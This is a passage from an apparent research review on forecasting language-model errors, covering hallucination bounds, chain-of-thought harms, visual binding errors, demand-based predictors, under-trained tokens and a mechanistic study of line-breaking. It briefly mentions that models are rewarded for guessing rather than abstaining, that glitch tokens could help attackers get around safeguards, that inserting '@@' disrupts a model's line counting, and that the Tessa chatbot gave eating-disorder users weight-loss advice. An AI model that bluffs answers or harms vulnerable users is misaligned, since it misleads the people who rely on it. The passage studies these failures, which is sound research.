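McCoy and colleagues deliberately limit their predictions to the form "X is harder than Y". Improbable answers reduced GPT-4's accuracy by 9 points when it formed words from initials and by 81 points when it moved the articles in a sentence, and the theory fits both results equally well. The size of the effect in the Bayesian calculation depends on how inaccurate the model's likelihoods are. The researchers had no independent measure of that inaccuracy, so they could not have calculated either figure in advance. A developer could use the theory to choose test cases, but not to estimate how many errors users will see.

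Researchers may be able to measure some of the missing quantities. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) describes an experiment in which small models receive random strings of letters and must output the cipher shift that produced them. No shift fits a random string better than any other, so a consistent preference for a shift of 13 would have to come from the model's prior. With a similar measure of the likelihoods, a theorist could try to forecast the size of the effect for a particular model and task.

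A prediction that gives only the direction of an effect can still be wrong. Three results would count against the theory: equal accuracy on probable and improbable answers when the model makes many errors, a large gap in accuracy between sorting numbers in ascending and descending order, and a tendency to replace ordinary sentences with strange ones. Claude 3's result with initials was a small failure of such a prediction. But a theorist can dismiss the absence of an effect by saying that the task was too easy or too hard, as with o1 and Gemini. To prevent this, researchers would have to state beforehand the range of accuracy in which the effect must appear.

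The theory's predictions are also less definite for models with several kinds of training. Before reporting o1's results, McCoy and colleagues wrote that training for reasoning might weaken the effects and that next-word prediction might preserve them, so almost any result short of a complete reversal would have fitted what they wrote. They also point out that any system that models the distribution of text would probably favour likely answers, and that any system that learns statistically would probably do better on common tasks. The successful predictions are therefore evidence that answer probability and task frequency matter, but they don't show that next-word prediction in particular is the cause.

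### A lower bound on hallucination

A second theory based on pre-training does give a number for hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements. Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved the original result in 2024. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) extended it to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". As an illustration, they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

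The theory applies most directly to arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts. It relies on three quantities:

- **Calibration.** A base model is calibrated, in the sense needed here, if the answers to which it gives high probability make up the same share of its own output as of the training text. The difference between the two shares is δ. Pre-training should make δ small, because if the model gave these answers too much or too little probability overall, scaling them all up or down would improve its predictions.
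- **Missing mass.** This is the probability that the next statement from the same source will be one that the training data did not contain. It can't be observed directly, but Alan Turing showed how to estimate it from the share of a sample that appears exactly once. If a collector catches 100 butterflies and 20 of them are the only one of their species, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is about 20%.
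- **Singleton rate.** This applies Turing's estimate to training data. It is the number of questions that the data answers exactly once, divided by the total number of training examples.

For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, and m is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question. The error rate is an average over questions, weighted by how often each comes up in the training data.

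Suppose the training data contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of them are the only mention of that person's birthday, so the singleton rate is 20%. Each question has 364 wrong answers, which makes the second term about 0.5 percentage points, and the third term is about 1.5 points. A perfectly calibrated base model would therefore give a wrong birthday at least about 18% of the time. With only 100,000 statements and the same singleton rate, the third term would be about 33 points and the bound would fall below zero, which any error rate satisfies.

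The 20 million people whom the text mentioned once, the singletons, matter because their number indicates how often questions will concern people whose birthdays never appeared. A calibrated model will give dates for some of these unseen people, as text like its training data would, and nearly all of those dates will be wrong. The errors need not concern the singletons themselves, since a model could memorise all of their birthdays. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model can keep its error rate close to the singleton rate, so the bound is about as high as it could be.

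### Why generating is harder than judging

The proof compares writing an answer with taking a true-or-false quiz. Half the items in the quiz are valid statements drawn from the training source, and half are errors picked at random. The model's verdict is "valid" if it gives the statement a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. If V is the number of valid statements, then

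error rate ≥ 2 × quiz error rate − V/E − δ

Mistakes in the quiz lead to errors in the output in two ways. If the model accepts a false statement, it gives that statement a fairly high probability and will sometimes produce it. If it rejects true statements, then to be calibrated, a similar share of its output must be statements with low probabilities. There are too few true statements to fill that share, so most of it must be false.

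The same argument covers errors from a model that is too simple for its task. Older systems called trigram models predicted each word from the previous two. After "She lost it and was completely out of", such a model uses only the words "out of", so it makes the same prediction as it would if the sentence began with "He". The next word should be "her" after "She" and "his" after "He", so if both sentences are equally common, the prediction will be wrong at least half the time.

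Kalai and colleagues put letter-counting errors in this category. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and correctly counted one. The researchers suggest that tokens cause part of the difficulty, since the network receives pieces of words rather than letters. McCoy and colleagues found that GPT-4 could spell 99.9% of single-token words correctly but still miscounted lists of letters, so tokens probably don't explain their results, and counting errors may well have more than one cause.

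### Models that may decline to answer

A serious objection to applying the bound is that it concerns base models, while most people use post-trained models. A model that always says "I don't know" never hallucinates. Kalai and colleagues agree that hallucinations are "inevitable only for base models". Their example of a model that doesn't hallucinate is a program that uses a database of questions and a calculator, and declines to answer anything else.

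The theorem remains true of such a program, because a program that declines so often is badly calibrated. In the birthday example, a model with no errors would need a δ of at least 18 percentage points. But the theorem then gives no useful forecast. OpenAI found that GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards, which is evidence that post-training changes calibration. A developer therefore can't take the singleton rate as a minimum error rate for the finished assistant.

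Kalai and colleagues reply that models could learn to decline, but developers reward them for guessing. They reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit. When declining earns no credit, even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold t in each question, then giving one point for a correct answer, zero for "I don't know", and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 90%, a model would lose nine points for a wrong answer. A model that was 50% sure would lose four points on average by answering, while one that was 95% sure would gain half a point.

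This reply is a plausible argument about incentives, but it does not give a hallucination rate. It does imply that models trained and graded with such penalties should hallucinate less than similar models graded only on correct answers, which developers could test.

Testing the bound requires counting the singletons in the training data. Kalai and colleagues cite an empirical study of hallucinations, singleton rates and calibration by Miao and Kearns (2025). Developers of commercial models seldom publish their training data, so outsiders have to rely on rougher evidence. The birthday results from McCoy and colleagues are consistent with the theory, since all five models did worse on less probable names, but the results don't test the predicted rate.

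### Hallucination without calibration

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that bad calibration alone would not keep a model from hallucinating. They define innovation as the total probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data. Using the framework of Kalai and Vempala, they prove that a model that innovates will hallucinate with high probability, whether or not it is calibrated.

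Suppose one in 365 unseen claims about birthdays is true, and nothing in the training data helps identify which. If a model makes unseen claims in 10% of its output, on average about 9.97% of its output will be false. Das and Srivastava also show that more training data alone cannot eliminate hallucination if the model continues to make unseen claims. One of the original bounds had left open the possibility that enough data would do so, because the bound became weaker as the training data grew.

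These results depend heavily on the assumption that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. That assumption is reasonable for birthdays but wrong for arithmetic, where a model can correctly add two numbers whose sum never appeared in its training data. The theorem therefore has little bearing on errors in reasoning. It also does not rule out a model that declines to answer or repeats only what it has seen.

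Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, derive hallucinations from a different cause, limited memory. They assume that the training data is perfect and contains every fact that counts as true, so a model could avoid all errors by rejecting everything else. The difficulty is storing the facts precisely enough. If a model must accept every true statement and may wrongly accept a share ε of false ones, it needs about

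log₂(1/ε) bits of memory per fact

Limiting wrongly accepted false statements to one in 1,000 takes about 10 bits per fact, and limiting them to one in a million takes about 20. Each extra bit halves the error rate, so reaching exactly zero takes a great many bits per fact when false statements vastly outnumber true ones.

Guo and Li also work out the best way for a model to use a fixed amount of memory under a standard training objective. It is to give high confidence to all the facts and exactly the same confidence to some false statements, rather than to become slightly unsure about everything. They find this tendency in small networks trained on random strings and in larger models fine-tuned on made-up identification numbers and real ISBNs, the codes that identify books.

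The two explanations suggest different remedies. If models hallucinate mainly because developers reward guessing, better scoring should help a great deal. If some false statements receive the same confidence as true ones, a confidence threshold cannot separate them, and raising it would also make the model refuse questions it could have answered correctly. Guo and Li expect better results from having the model look facts up in an outside source, since it then doesn't have to store them.

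Researchers could compare the theories by training a model on a closed list, with every entry repeated several times, and then asking it about entries that don't exist. Because the repetition leaves no singletons, the bound from Kalai and colleagues would allow an error rate of zero. Guo and Li would still predict some confident errors if the model lacked the memory to store the list exactly.

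## Forecasts from theories of human thinking

Researchers use more than a century of psychological findings on the weaknesses of human thinking to forecast model errors in two ways. One is to predict that models share a particular human weakness, such as confusing the colours and shapes of objects seen at a glance. The other is to rate the mental demands of tasks, such as logic or specialist knowledge, and predict that a model will fail where those demands exceed its abilities. These ratings could be useful even if models and people make quite different mistakes. Both approaches face McCoy and colleagues' objection that human-centred tests may overlook weaknesses that people don't have.

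### When step-by-step reasoning should hurt

Chain-of-thought reasoning usually improves a model's answers, especially in mathematics, but sometimes makes them worse. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) used psychology to predict when it would do harm.

The researchers chose six tasks on which people do worse when they put their thoughts into words, and asked whether the cause of the human failure would also affect a model. In three tasks, the cause seemed to be that language suits the problem badly or draws people towards rules that are too simple, which should also affect a language model. In the other three, the cause was something models don't share, such as a short memory, so putting reasoning into words was less likely to harm their performance.

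The table gives GPT-4o's results. For the labels, it shows how many rounds of practice the model needed, so a lower number is better.

| Task | Harm expected? | Direct answer | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising words from an artificial grammar | Yes | 87.5% | 64.4% |
| Recognising a face | Yes | 64.0% | 51.2% |
| Learning labels that have exceptions | Yes | 2.9 rounds | 12.5 rounds |
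| Spotting a contradiction (largest set of sentences) | Less likely | 53.2% | 93.9% |
| Judging water levels in tilted cups | Less likely | 38% | 40% |
| Choosing the best of four apartments (easiest choices) | Less likely | 80% | 87% |

In the grammar task, the model saw 15 made-up words that followed hidden rules and judged whether a new word followed the same rules. People can often do this without being able to explain how. In the face task, the model saw a face and had to find the same person among five pictures that all fitted one verbal description, so describing the face did not help.

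The label task shows most clearly how reasoning can do harm. The model had to learn which of two labels belonged to each of ten vehicles, with feedback after every guess. One feature predicted the right label for eight of the ten, and each vehicle had a unique licence plate. Without reasoning, GPT-4o learned all the labels in two or three rounds. With reasoning, it still got only about eight right after 15 rounds, apparently because it kept applying the rule that worked for most of them. Strong instructions to match the licence plates removed the difference.

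Other models mostly followed the same pattern. Reasoning slowed down all three models that attempted the label task and lowered the scores of all six models tested on the face task, although one of those drops could easily have been due to chance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception on the grammar task, where its score rose from 65.9% to 67.7%. The largest drop on that task, 36 points, was from GPT-4o to OpenAI's o1-preview, whose reasoning Liu and colleagues could not turn off. Other differences between the two models may explain part of the gap.

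Results on the remaining tasks were mixed, as expected. People who try to explain how two contradictory statements could both be true become worse at noticing the contradiction. But the people in that experiment had no training in logic, whereas models have been trained on a great deal of it. Reasoning helped GPT-4o enormously on this task, but it lowered the scores of Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus by 4 to 8 points on the two larger sets of sentences. It made no significant difference on the cup task, in which people do better by imagining the movement, which models have never physically experienced. Reasoning mostly helped on the apartment task, where people had seen 48 facts for four seconds each but the models could reread them all.

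Liu and colleagues then checked whether using psychology to choose tasks had revealed more failures than choosing tasks at random would have. They compared their 50 results with 378 comparisons from earlier research on chain-of-thought. In 100,000 random samples of 50 from the earlier results, none had as large an average drop in performance, and only 11 had as many drops. This is good evidence that psychology helped, but it is probably weaker than the test suggests, because the 50 results come from only six tasks and several models failing on the same task are not independent successes for the theory.

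The paper also doesn't mention registering the predictions. It presents the differences between people and models partly as explanations of the mixed results, so readers can't tell how firmly the researchers expected those results. Liu and colleagues point out that adapting the three tasks for models may have removed what made them hard for people.

### Deliberation in newer models

Many newer models reason before answering by default, and this still hurts them on some tasks. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tested models on simple character operations, such as checking for palindromes. When the prompt included one worked example, Qwen3.6-27B did better with reasoning turned off, while Gemma4-31B did about equally well either way. In *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, longer reasoning helped with questions about what a speaker meant, but hurt on some trick questions about wording and everyday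 physics, where the model's first answer was sometimes right.

These results support the claim that reasoning can do harm, but they come from different tasks, so they don't show whether newer models would still fail on grammars, faces and exceptions. It is also unclear whether human psychology would have predicted them. For example, *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that longer deliberation was associated with failure on theory-of-mind tasks, which ask what other people believe or want. This fits poorly with the benefit BrainBench found on social questions. Harder questions may cause both long reasoning and wrong answers, but limiting the length of the reasoning reduced the problem, so length itself probably contributed.

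A rival explanation makes no use of psychology. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that accuracy typically rises as reasoning gets longer, then peaks and falls. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) describes research that attributes this to errors building up at each step. If every step has a 2% chance of introducing a mistake, 10 steps will be free of mistakes 82% of the time, but 50 steps only 36%. The same research found that the best reasoning length shrinks as models become more capable.

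Researchers could separate the two explanations by having a model reason at the same length about faces and about contradictions. If errors simply accumulate, performance should drop on both tasks, provided their steps are equally difficult. If Liu and colleagues are right, it should drop mainly on the face task.

To avoid such harm, a developer may also need to do more than reword the prompt. Researchers at the Wharton School asked models with built-in reasoning to think step by step on difficult science questions. The request improved the results of o3-mini and o4-mini by about 3% and worsened those of Gemini Flash 2.5 by about the same amount.

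### Keeping objects' features apart

When a person glances at a green square and a red circle, the brain has to register which colour belongs to which shape. Psychologists call this the binding problem. People solve it by attending to one object at a time, and when rushed they sometimes report seeing a red square that wasn't there.

In *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024) predicted that models that process both images and text would make the same kind of mistake. They reasoned that such a model probably represents "red" and "square" separately and reuses those representations across objects. This helps it recognise combinations it has rarely seen, but if it can't attend to objects one at a time, the features of different objects can interfere with each other.

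Claude Sonnet 3.5, Gemini Ultra 1.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4v were tested on a visual search task from psychology. When the target was the only green object among red ones, all four models were right every time, even with 50 other objects in the picture. In a harder version, the target was a green L among red Ls and green Ts, so the models had to combine colour and shape to find it. Accuracy was about 90% with five objects and fell substantially as the number grew. The number of objects alone can't explain the drop, because it made no difference in the easier version.

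Counting was a test that the theory could more easily have failed. The models counted up to about five objects well and did much worse with six or more, which is close to the limit for people counting at a glance. The theory also implies that objects with different colours and shapes should be easier to count than identical ones, because their representations overlap less. Someone judging difficulty by how complicated the picture looks would probably have expected the opposite. As the theory implied, the models did best when every object had its own colour and shape, and worst when all the objects were identical.

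For a third experiment, the researchers used the theory to define a measure that anyone can calculate before showing a picture to a model. They counted the sets of three objects in which one pair shares a feature and another pair shares a different one. A green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle form such a triplet, and a model that mixes up their features might report a yellow X. Replacing the yellow triangle with a blue circle leaves three objects but no triplet. Models made the most errors when describing pictures with the most triplets. Image generators such as DALL-E 3 showed the same pattern when drawing scenes from descriptions. Errors also rose with the number of objects, so a tester should use both counts.

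The theory also suggests that showing the model fewer objects at once should reduce errors. Campbell and colleagues gave models a puzzle that required matching pairs of objects by their relations, such as "same shape, different colour". When they split the picture into three separate images, GPT-4v's accuracy on the puzzle rose from 91% to 99%, and its accuracy at listing every object's features rose from 85% to 100%. Gemini's accuracy on the puzzle rose only from 56% to 60%, but it could already list all the features correctly, so binding was probably not its main difficulty. Claude solved every puzzle in both versions.

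Two papers from 2026 suggest that the weakness remains. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* describes persistent failures on scenes with several objects, and discusses having models give explicit coordinates for objects, which resembles how people attend to one thing at a time. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* studied CLIP, a network that matches images with captions. CLIP recognises colours and shapes but has trouble matching a caption to the image that pairs them as described, even though researchers can recover the information about objects from its internal activity. Neither paper repeats the 2024 tests on the strongest current models, so it is uncertain how often those models make binding errors.

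### Intuitive errors that disappeared

A human weakness may also appear in one generation of models and disappear in the next. The cognitive reflection test consists of puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

*Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) found that language models gave more intuitive but wrong answers as they grew larger, until the ChatGPT models, which mostly answered correctly. A forecaster extending the earlier trend would have wrongly predicted more errors.

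One possible reason was that the ChatGPT models often wrote out their reasoning, much as a person might work through the puzzle on paper. To test this, the researchers told them to give the shortest possible answer without explanation. The models made more mistakes but still solved the great majority of the puzzles, so they did not fit well with the account of human thinking in which people fall for the tempting answer unless they stop to think. The researchers concluded that the models had developed good intuitions, though training on many similar puzzles could have produced the same result.

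Resemblance to a human error is thus weak evidence that the error will last. A forecast is more likely to be right if researchers identify the limitation behind the error and can check whether a new model still has it. Campbell and colleagues come closest to this, because their theory predicts that binding errors should shrink if a model starts processing objects one at a time.

### Rating what a task demands

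Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, use psychology to describe tasks rather than to predict particular human errors. They rate each test question on 18 scales. Eleven cover mental abilities such as attention, logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The last two cover how unusual the question is and how much work it involves, which also make it harder.

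Each scale runs from 0, meaning no demand, to 5 or more. Its written guide describes each level and gives three examples of each. GPT-4o used these guides to rate 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks. To check the ratings, five people rated a sample and discussed their differences until they agreed. GPT-4o's agreement with them averaged 0.86, where 1 would be perfect. A nineteenth number measures how hard the answer is to guess, and is 75% for a question with four options and close to 100% for a good open question.

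The ratings show that some benchmarks don't measure what their names suggest. For example, a set of civil service exam questions meant to test logical reasoning also made considerable demands on most of the other scales, so a model could fail them for reasons unrelated to logic.

To measure a model's ability on one scale, the researchers follow three steps:

1. Run the model on the rated items.
2. For each level of the scale, keep only the items that demand no more than that level on every other scale. Failures are then more likely to come from the ability in question.
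3. Plot the success rate at each level and fit an S-shaped curve. The ability is the level at which the model succeeds half the time.

A simple version of the curve is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(s × (demand − ability)))

where s sets how steeply success falls. On knowledge of natural science, Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3. Its average score on the relevant items was 62%. If a benchmark designer added many copies of the hardest items, the average would drop below 40%, but the ability would still be 4.3, because the success rate at each level would not change.

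To fit the top of the curve, Zhou and colleagues add an artificial point, a success rate of zero at level 20, and give it half the total weight. The items provide little information about levels above 5, so abilities in that range depend partly on this choice.

### One item from rating to forecast

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model will correctly answer that nothing follows about As and Es from these premises: every A is a B, some Bs are Cs, no C is a D, and every D is an E.

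Zhou and colleagues suggest that a puzzle like this might be at level 4 for logical reasoning and level 0 for understanding other minds. In a different kind of problem, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the question is where Sally will look for it. That question might be at level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

If a model's ability in logical reasoning is 4.3 and s is 1, the formula gives it a 57% chance of solving the first puzzle. A model with an ability of 3 would have a 27% chance. These figures assume that nothing else about the puzzle causes trouble, such as medical terms the model doesn't know.

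The researchers train a separate predictor for each model that considers all 19 of an item's ratings together. The predictor is a random forest, which combines the predictions of many simple decision trees, and it learns from past items which combinations of ratings led to failure. For a new item, GPT-4o supplies the ratings and the forest gives the model's probability of success, without running the model on that item. Training one forest takes four seconds on a laptop processor.

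### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar tasks

Zhou and colleagues compared this predictor with two black-box predictors, which learn from the text of a question without an account of what makes it hard. One was a random forest that used word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. The other was a small Llama model fine-tuned to predict success, which took 300 hours of computing for each model whose success it predicted.

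They tested all three on 15 models in three ways. The easiest test used new items from tasks the predictor was trained on. The other two held out whole tasks and whole benchmarks, respectively. The table gives the average AUROC, weighted toward more accurate models.

| What was new | Demand ratings | Fine-tuned Llama | Word embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items only | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Whole tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
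| Whole benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

On familiar tasks, the ratings did no better than the fine-tuned Llama at separating successes from failures. Their advantage appeared as tasks became less familiar, which is where developers most need a forecast. On new benchmarks, the word-embedding predictor did slightly worse than guessing. The ratings also gave more trustworthy probabilities there, with forecasts that differed from actual success rates by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the fine-tuned Llama.

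But the advantage was much smaller for reasoning models. On new benchmarks, the ratings beat the fine-tuned Llama by an average of about 0.08 for the nine ordinary models but only 0.02 for the six reasoning models. For o1, the ratings scored 0.710 and Llama scored 0.704. This is a concern because most leading models now reason before answering. Zhou and colleagues attribute the smaller advantage to a shortage of very difficult items and propose extending the scales beyond level 5. Their explanation seems plausible, since o1 got 84% of the items right.

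The main comparison also doesn't include a plain difficulty score. Outperforming a black box shows that the ratings contain useful information, but a simpler measure might contain much of it too. The researchers found that six of the scales were enough for similar accuracy, and they expected the non-psychological features to contribute importantly to the predictions. One of these features, an item's unusualness, is close to the task frequency in McCoy and colleagues' training-task theory.

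The predictor forecasts only whether an answer will be right. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a system could use such forecasts to decline a request when a wrong answer would do serious harm, but somebody would have to estimate that harm separately.

### Whether human abilities describe models

Critics of these methods doubt that human concepts such as "reasoning ability" correspond to anything stable in a language model. Psychologists call this a question of construct validity, meaning whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. They usually study it by giving many tests to many people. If people who do well on one vocabulary test also do well on others, a common ability probably explains the pattern.

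Kearns's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2025), shows that when researchers apply this method to models, the "ability" it extracts can often be little more than model size. Larger models tend to do better on almost everything, so scores rise and fall together for a reason that has no human counterpart. A forecaster relying on this "ability" would expect fewer errors from a bigger model but have little idea where the remaining errors will be.

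Kearns still supports looking for abilities, and the thesis proposes a statistical model for doing so. In this model, size affects abilities, and benchmark scores depend on abilities and some measurement error. It fitted results from a large public leaderboard better than the standard method from psychology, after accounting for its complexity. It also predicted scores on unseen benchmarks more accurately than a method based on scaling laws, which relate performance to size.

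Zhou and colleagues take a different approach, which avoids the particular problem that Kearns identifies. They score a model's abilities by comparing its results with fixed descriptions of what each item demands, so they don't need a population of people or models. Adding more models to the study would not change any existing score, and a developer can measure a new model without waiting for others to compare it with.

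The reply does not settle whether the scales describe what is difficult for a model. People wrote the level descriptions, and the scale for the amount of work is based on how long a competent person would need. GPT-4 counted 30 letters far more accurately than 29, yet a rater would presumably give both items the same levels, in which case a predictor that uses only those levels could not distinguish them. Zhou and colleagues accept that there is no true level to check a rating against and treat successful prediction as part of the evidence for the scales. That standard is sensible, but under it the weaker results for reasoning models count against the scales as well as the choice of items.

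### Making tests state their theory

A test based on a sound psychological theory can still mislead if it covers only part of that theory. *Theory Trace Card* (Karimi-Malekabadi, Abdurahman et al., 2026) argues that this often happens with tests of social abilities. For example, many benchmarks for "theory of mind" test only whether a model can identify the false beliefs of a character in a story. Psychologists also count understanding other people's emotions as part of theory of mind, so a high score on false beliefs is weak evidence of how a model will treat someone who is upset.

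In January 2026 they proposed that every such test should come with a short card that states the theory of the ability, the parts of the ability that the test exercises, the task and its scoring, and the limits on what a score can show. In one of their examples, a model reads about someone's situation and picks the person's emotion from a list. The theory on the card divides empathy into sharing feelings, distinguishing oneself from others, taking another's perspective, and regulating one's own emotions. Of these, the test exercises only perspective-taking.

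A developer who read only the name "empathy test" might think a high-scoring model was ready for a helpline. The card would show that the score is no basis for that forecast. Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues illustrate the danger with Tessa, a chatbot for people with eating disorders, which its operator withdrew in 2023 after it gave users advice on losing weight and cutting calories.

The card documents a test but does not show that the underlying theory is true. Its designers acknowledge that two people might fill it in differently for the same test, but they see this as a useful sign of disagreement about the theory. They give worked examples but no experiment on whether cards improve decisions. To turn a card into a forecast, a developer would also have to predict in writing how a model with a given score will behave with real users, and then check the prediction.

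## Forecasts from a model's internal mechanisms

A model's weights and input completely determine the probabilities of its outputs, whereas human psychology may or may not describe what is difficult for a model. A forecaster who understood how the weights produce outputs could, in principle, predict errors from the weights and input alone. So far, researchers have worked out small parts of this computation and tried to predict errors from those.

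### Activations, attention heads, probes and ablation

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, which a series of layers then changes. The numbers at any point in this process are called activations. They depend on the input, whereas the model's weights stay fixed after training.

Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information between tokens. For every token, a head divides its attention among that token and the earlier ones, and mixes in information from each in proportion to the attention it receives. For example, when a model continues "The keys to the cabinet", a head that attends from "cabinet" back to "keys" could supply the information that the next word should be "are" and not "is".

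Probes, the simple classifiers that De Negri and colleagues used as alarms, can also read facts from the activations, such as whether the subject of the sentence is plural. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Researchers test whether it does through ablation, which means removing or flattening part of the network's activity and seeing how the output changes. If the model makes more grammatical mistakes without a particular head, that head probably contributes to the grammar. If nothing changes, the head may be irrelevant, or other parts of the network may do the same job. An account of a mechanism is causally faithful if interventions like these have the effects that the account implies.

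### Tokens that the training data left out

*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) made the most complete forecast of this kind, and one of the simplest. It used a model's weights to predict which tokens would make the model misbehave, before running the model on any of them.

Developers usually build the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, separately from the model and on a smaller body of text. Some tokens, of which "SolidGoldMagikarp" is the best known, are therefore in the vocabulary but almost never in the model's training data. When one of these tokens appears in an input, the model may hallucinate or produce garbled text.

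A token's input embedding is the list of numbers that represents it as it enters the network. An unusually small embedding suggests that the token is under-trained. In many models, training changes a token's input embedding only when the token appears in the text, apart from weight decay, which shrinks the embedding slightly at each step. If a token never appears, its embedding therefore stays near its small starting values or shrinks towards zero.

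Other models use the same embeddings for input and output, so every training step affects all of them. Each step makes the tokens that didn't come next less probable, which pushes the embeddings of unused tokens in roughly the same direction. For these models, Land and Bartolo average the embeddings of some tokens known to be unused, such as reserved placeholders. They then calculate how far each token's embedding E points away from this average u:

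distance = 1 − (E · u) / (|E| |u|)

The distance is 0 if both point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles, so a small distance is suspicious.

They tested the most suspicious 2% of tokens in each model, after excluding some that were unsuitable for prompts, by prompting the model to repeat each one. They counted a token as confirmed if the model always gave it a probability below 1%.

| Model | Tokens tested | Confirmed |
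|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 993 | 10 |
| GPT-2 XL | 999 | 67 |
| GPT-J 6B | 999 | 200 |
| Llama 2 70B | 639 | 32 |
| Llama 3 70B | 2,540 | 462 |
| Gemma 7B | 5,117 | 800 |
| Qwen1.5 72B Chat | 2,968 | 2,047 |

For one open model, OLMo, the repetition test was also run on all 49,575 suitable tokens to count the bad tokens that the forecast missed. It found 191 bad tokens, of which 175 were among the 993 flagged from the weights, so recall was 92%. Precision was only 18%, but that is about 46 times the base rate.

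The explanation also fits the differences between models. GPT-J uses GPT-2's tokenizer but was trained on different text, and it had three times as many confirmed tokens as GPT-2 XL. GPT-NeoX, whose tokenizer was trained on the same data as the model, had very few. Land and Bartolo offered this explanation after seeing the results, but anyone could test it on the next model that uses another model's tokenizer.

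A developer could get much the same list by counting tokens in its own training data, so the method is most useful to outsiders without that data. The test confirmed only that a model could not repeat a token. Land and Bartolo warn that such tokens could break software that relies on a model or help attackers get around its safeguards, but they did not measure how often either would happen.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters

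Predicting a failure from the way a model performs a task takes much more work. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text, such as old emails and source code. To continue such text, the model has to predict a line break whenever the next word would not fit. A person can easily see on the page whether a word will fit, but the model receives only a sequence of tokens, with no layout or character counts.

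The mechanism they found has four parts:

1. **Counting.** Heads in the first two layers estimate the number of characters since the last line break. Roughly speaking, they multiply the number of tokens by the average length of a token, about four characters, and correct for unusually long or short ones.
2. **Measuring the width.** At each line break, the activations record how long the line was.
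3. **Comparing.** Other heads, called boundary heads, attend to the previous line break when the current count is a little below the line width. Each responds most strongly at a different distance from the edge. One gives similar outputs with 5 and 17 characters left, so the model needs several to tell how much room remains.
4. **Choosing.** Later layers combine the remaining space with the length of the likely next word. If the word is too long, a line break becomes more probable.

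Ablation supported this account. When the researchers removed the part of the activations that represents the character count, the model's predictions became much worse where a line break came next but changed little elsewhere. They could also change whether the model broke the line by substituting a different count.

The researchers then used the mechanism to look for a way to make the model fail. Some of the counting heads normally attend from one line break to the previous one. On a wider range of text, the researchers found that these heads sometimes attended to the string "@@" instead. This string marks sections in a git diff, a record of changes to code, where it might make sense to start a line count from a different place. It has no such meaning in ordinary prose, so putting it there should disrupt the count.

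In a test sentence, the model had given the line break a probability of 79%. When the researchers inserted "@@" without changing the length of the lines, the heads divided their attention between the string and the previous line break, and the model's prediction changed. Inserting the string also disrupted the model's judgment when they asked it to compare the lengths of two lines.

For comparison, they inserted 180 different two-character strings at the same positions. Most moderately reduced the probability of a line break, but a line break usually remained the model's top prediction. Only a few strings severely disrupted the prediction, and most of these also came from code, such as ">>", "}}" and "||". In general, strings that drew more attention away from the line break disrupted the prediction more.

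This is a success for prediction from a mechanism, because few people would connect an odd string like "@@" with line lengths. But a tester who knew nothing about the attention heads could have run the same 180 strings and seen that "@@" was among the worst, as long as they had thought of testing line breaks. The researchers found the other damaging strings by trying them. A misplaced line break is also a very low-stakes error.

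Gurnee and colleagues recommend studying behaviours that a model performs consistently well, because the mechanisms are likely to be clearer. This advice is sensible for understanding networks but poorly suited to forecasting errors, since developers most need forecasts where a model is unreliable. The work was also slow. The team first studied the task with only probes and interventions and made little progress, partly because it did not know which quantities the network represented.

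It is not yet clear how general the mechanism is. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers had found neurons that tracked line length in older kinds of network by 2015. Gurnee and colleagues published maps of the line-breaking computation in two small open models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3 4B, for others to explore. In *Reproduction of the Anthropic's Counting Manifold* (2026), HarmlessAI attempted to repeat part of the study on Llama 3.1 8B, but this work does not yet support a firm conclusion. It is still unknown whether "@@" would mislead other models.

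### Forecasting which rule a model has learned

A model's performance on familiar inputs may not reveal which of several rules it has learned. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) deliberately created this situation in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* and tried to predict which rule a model had learned from its attention patterns.

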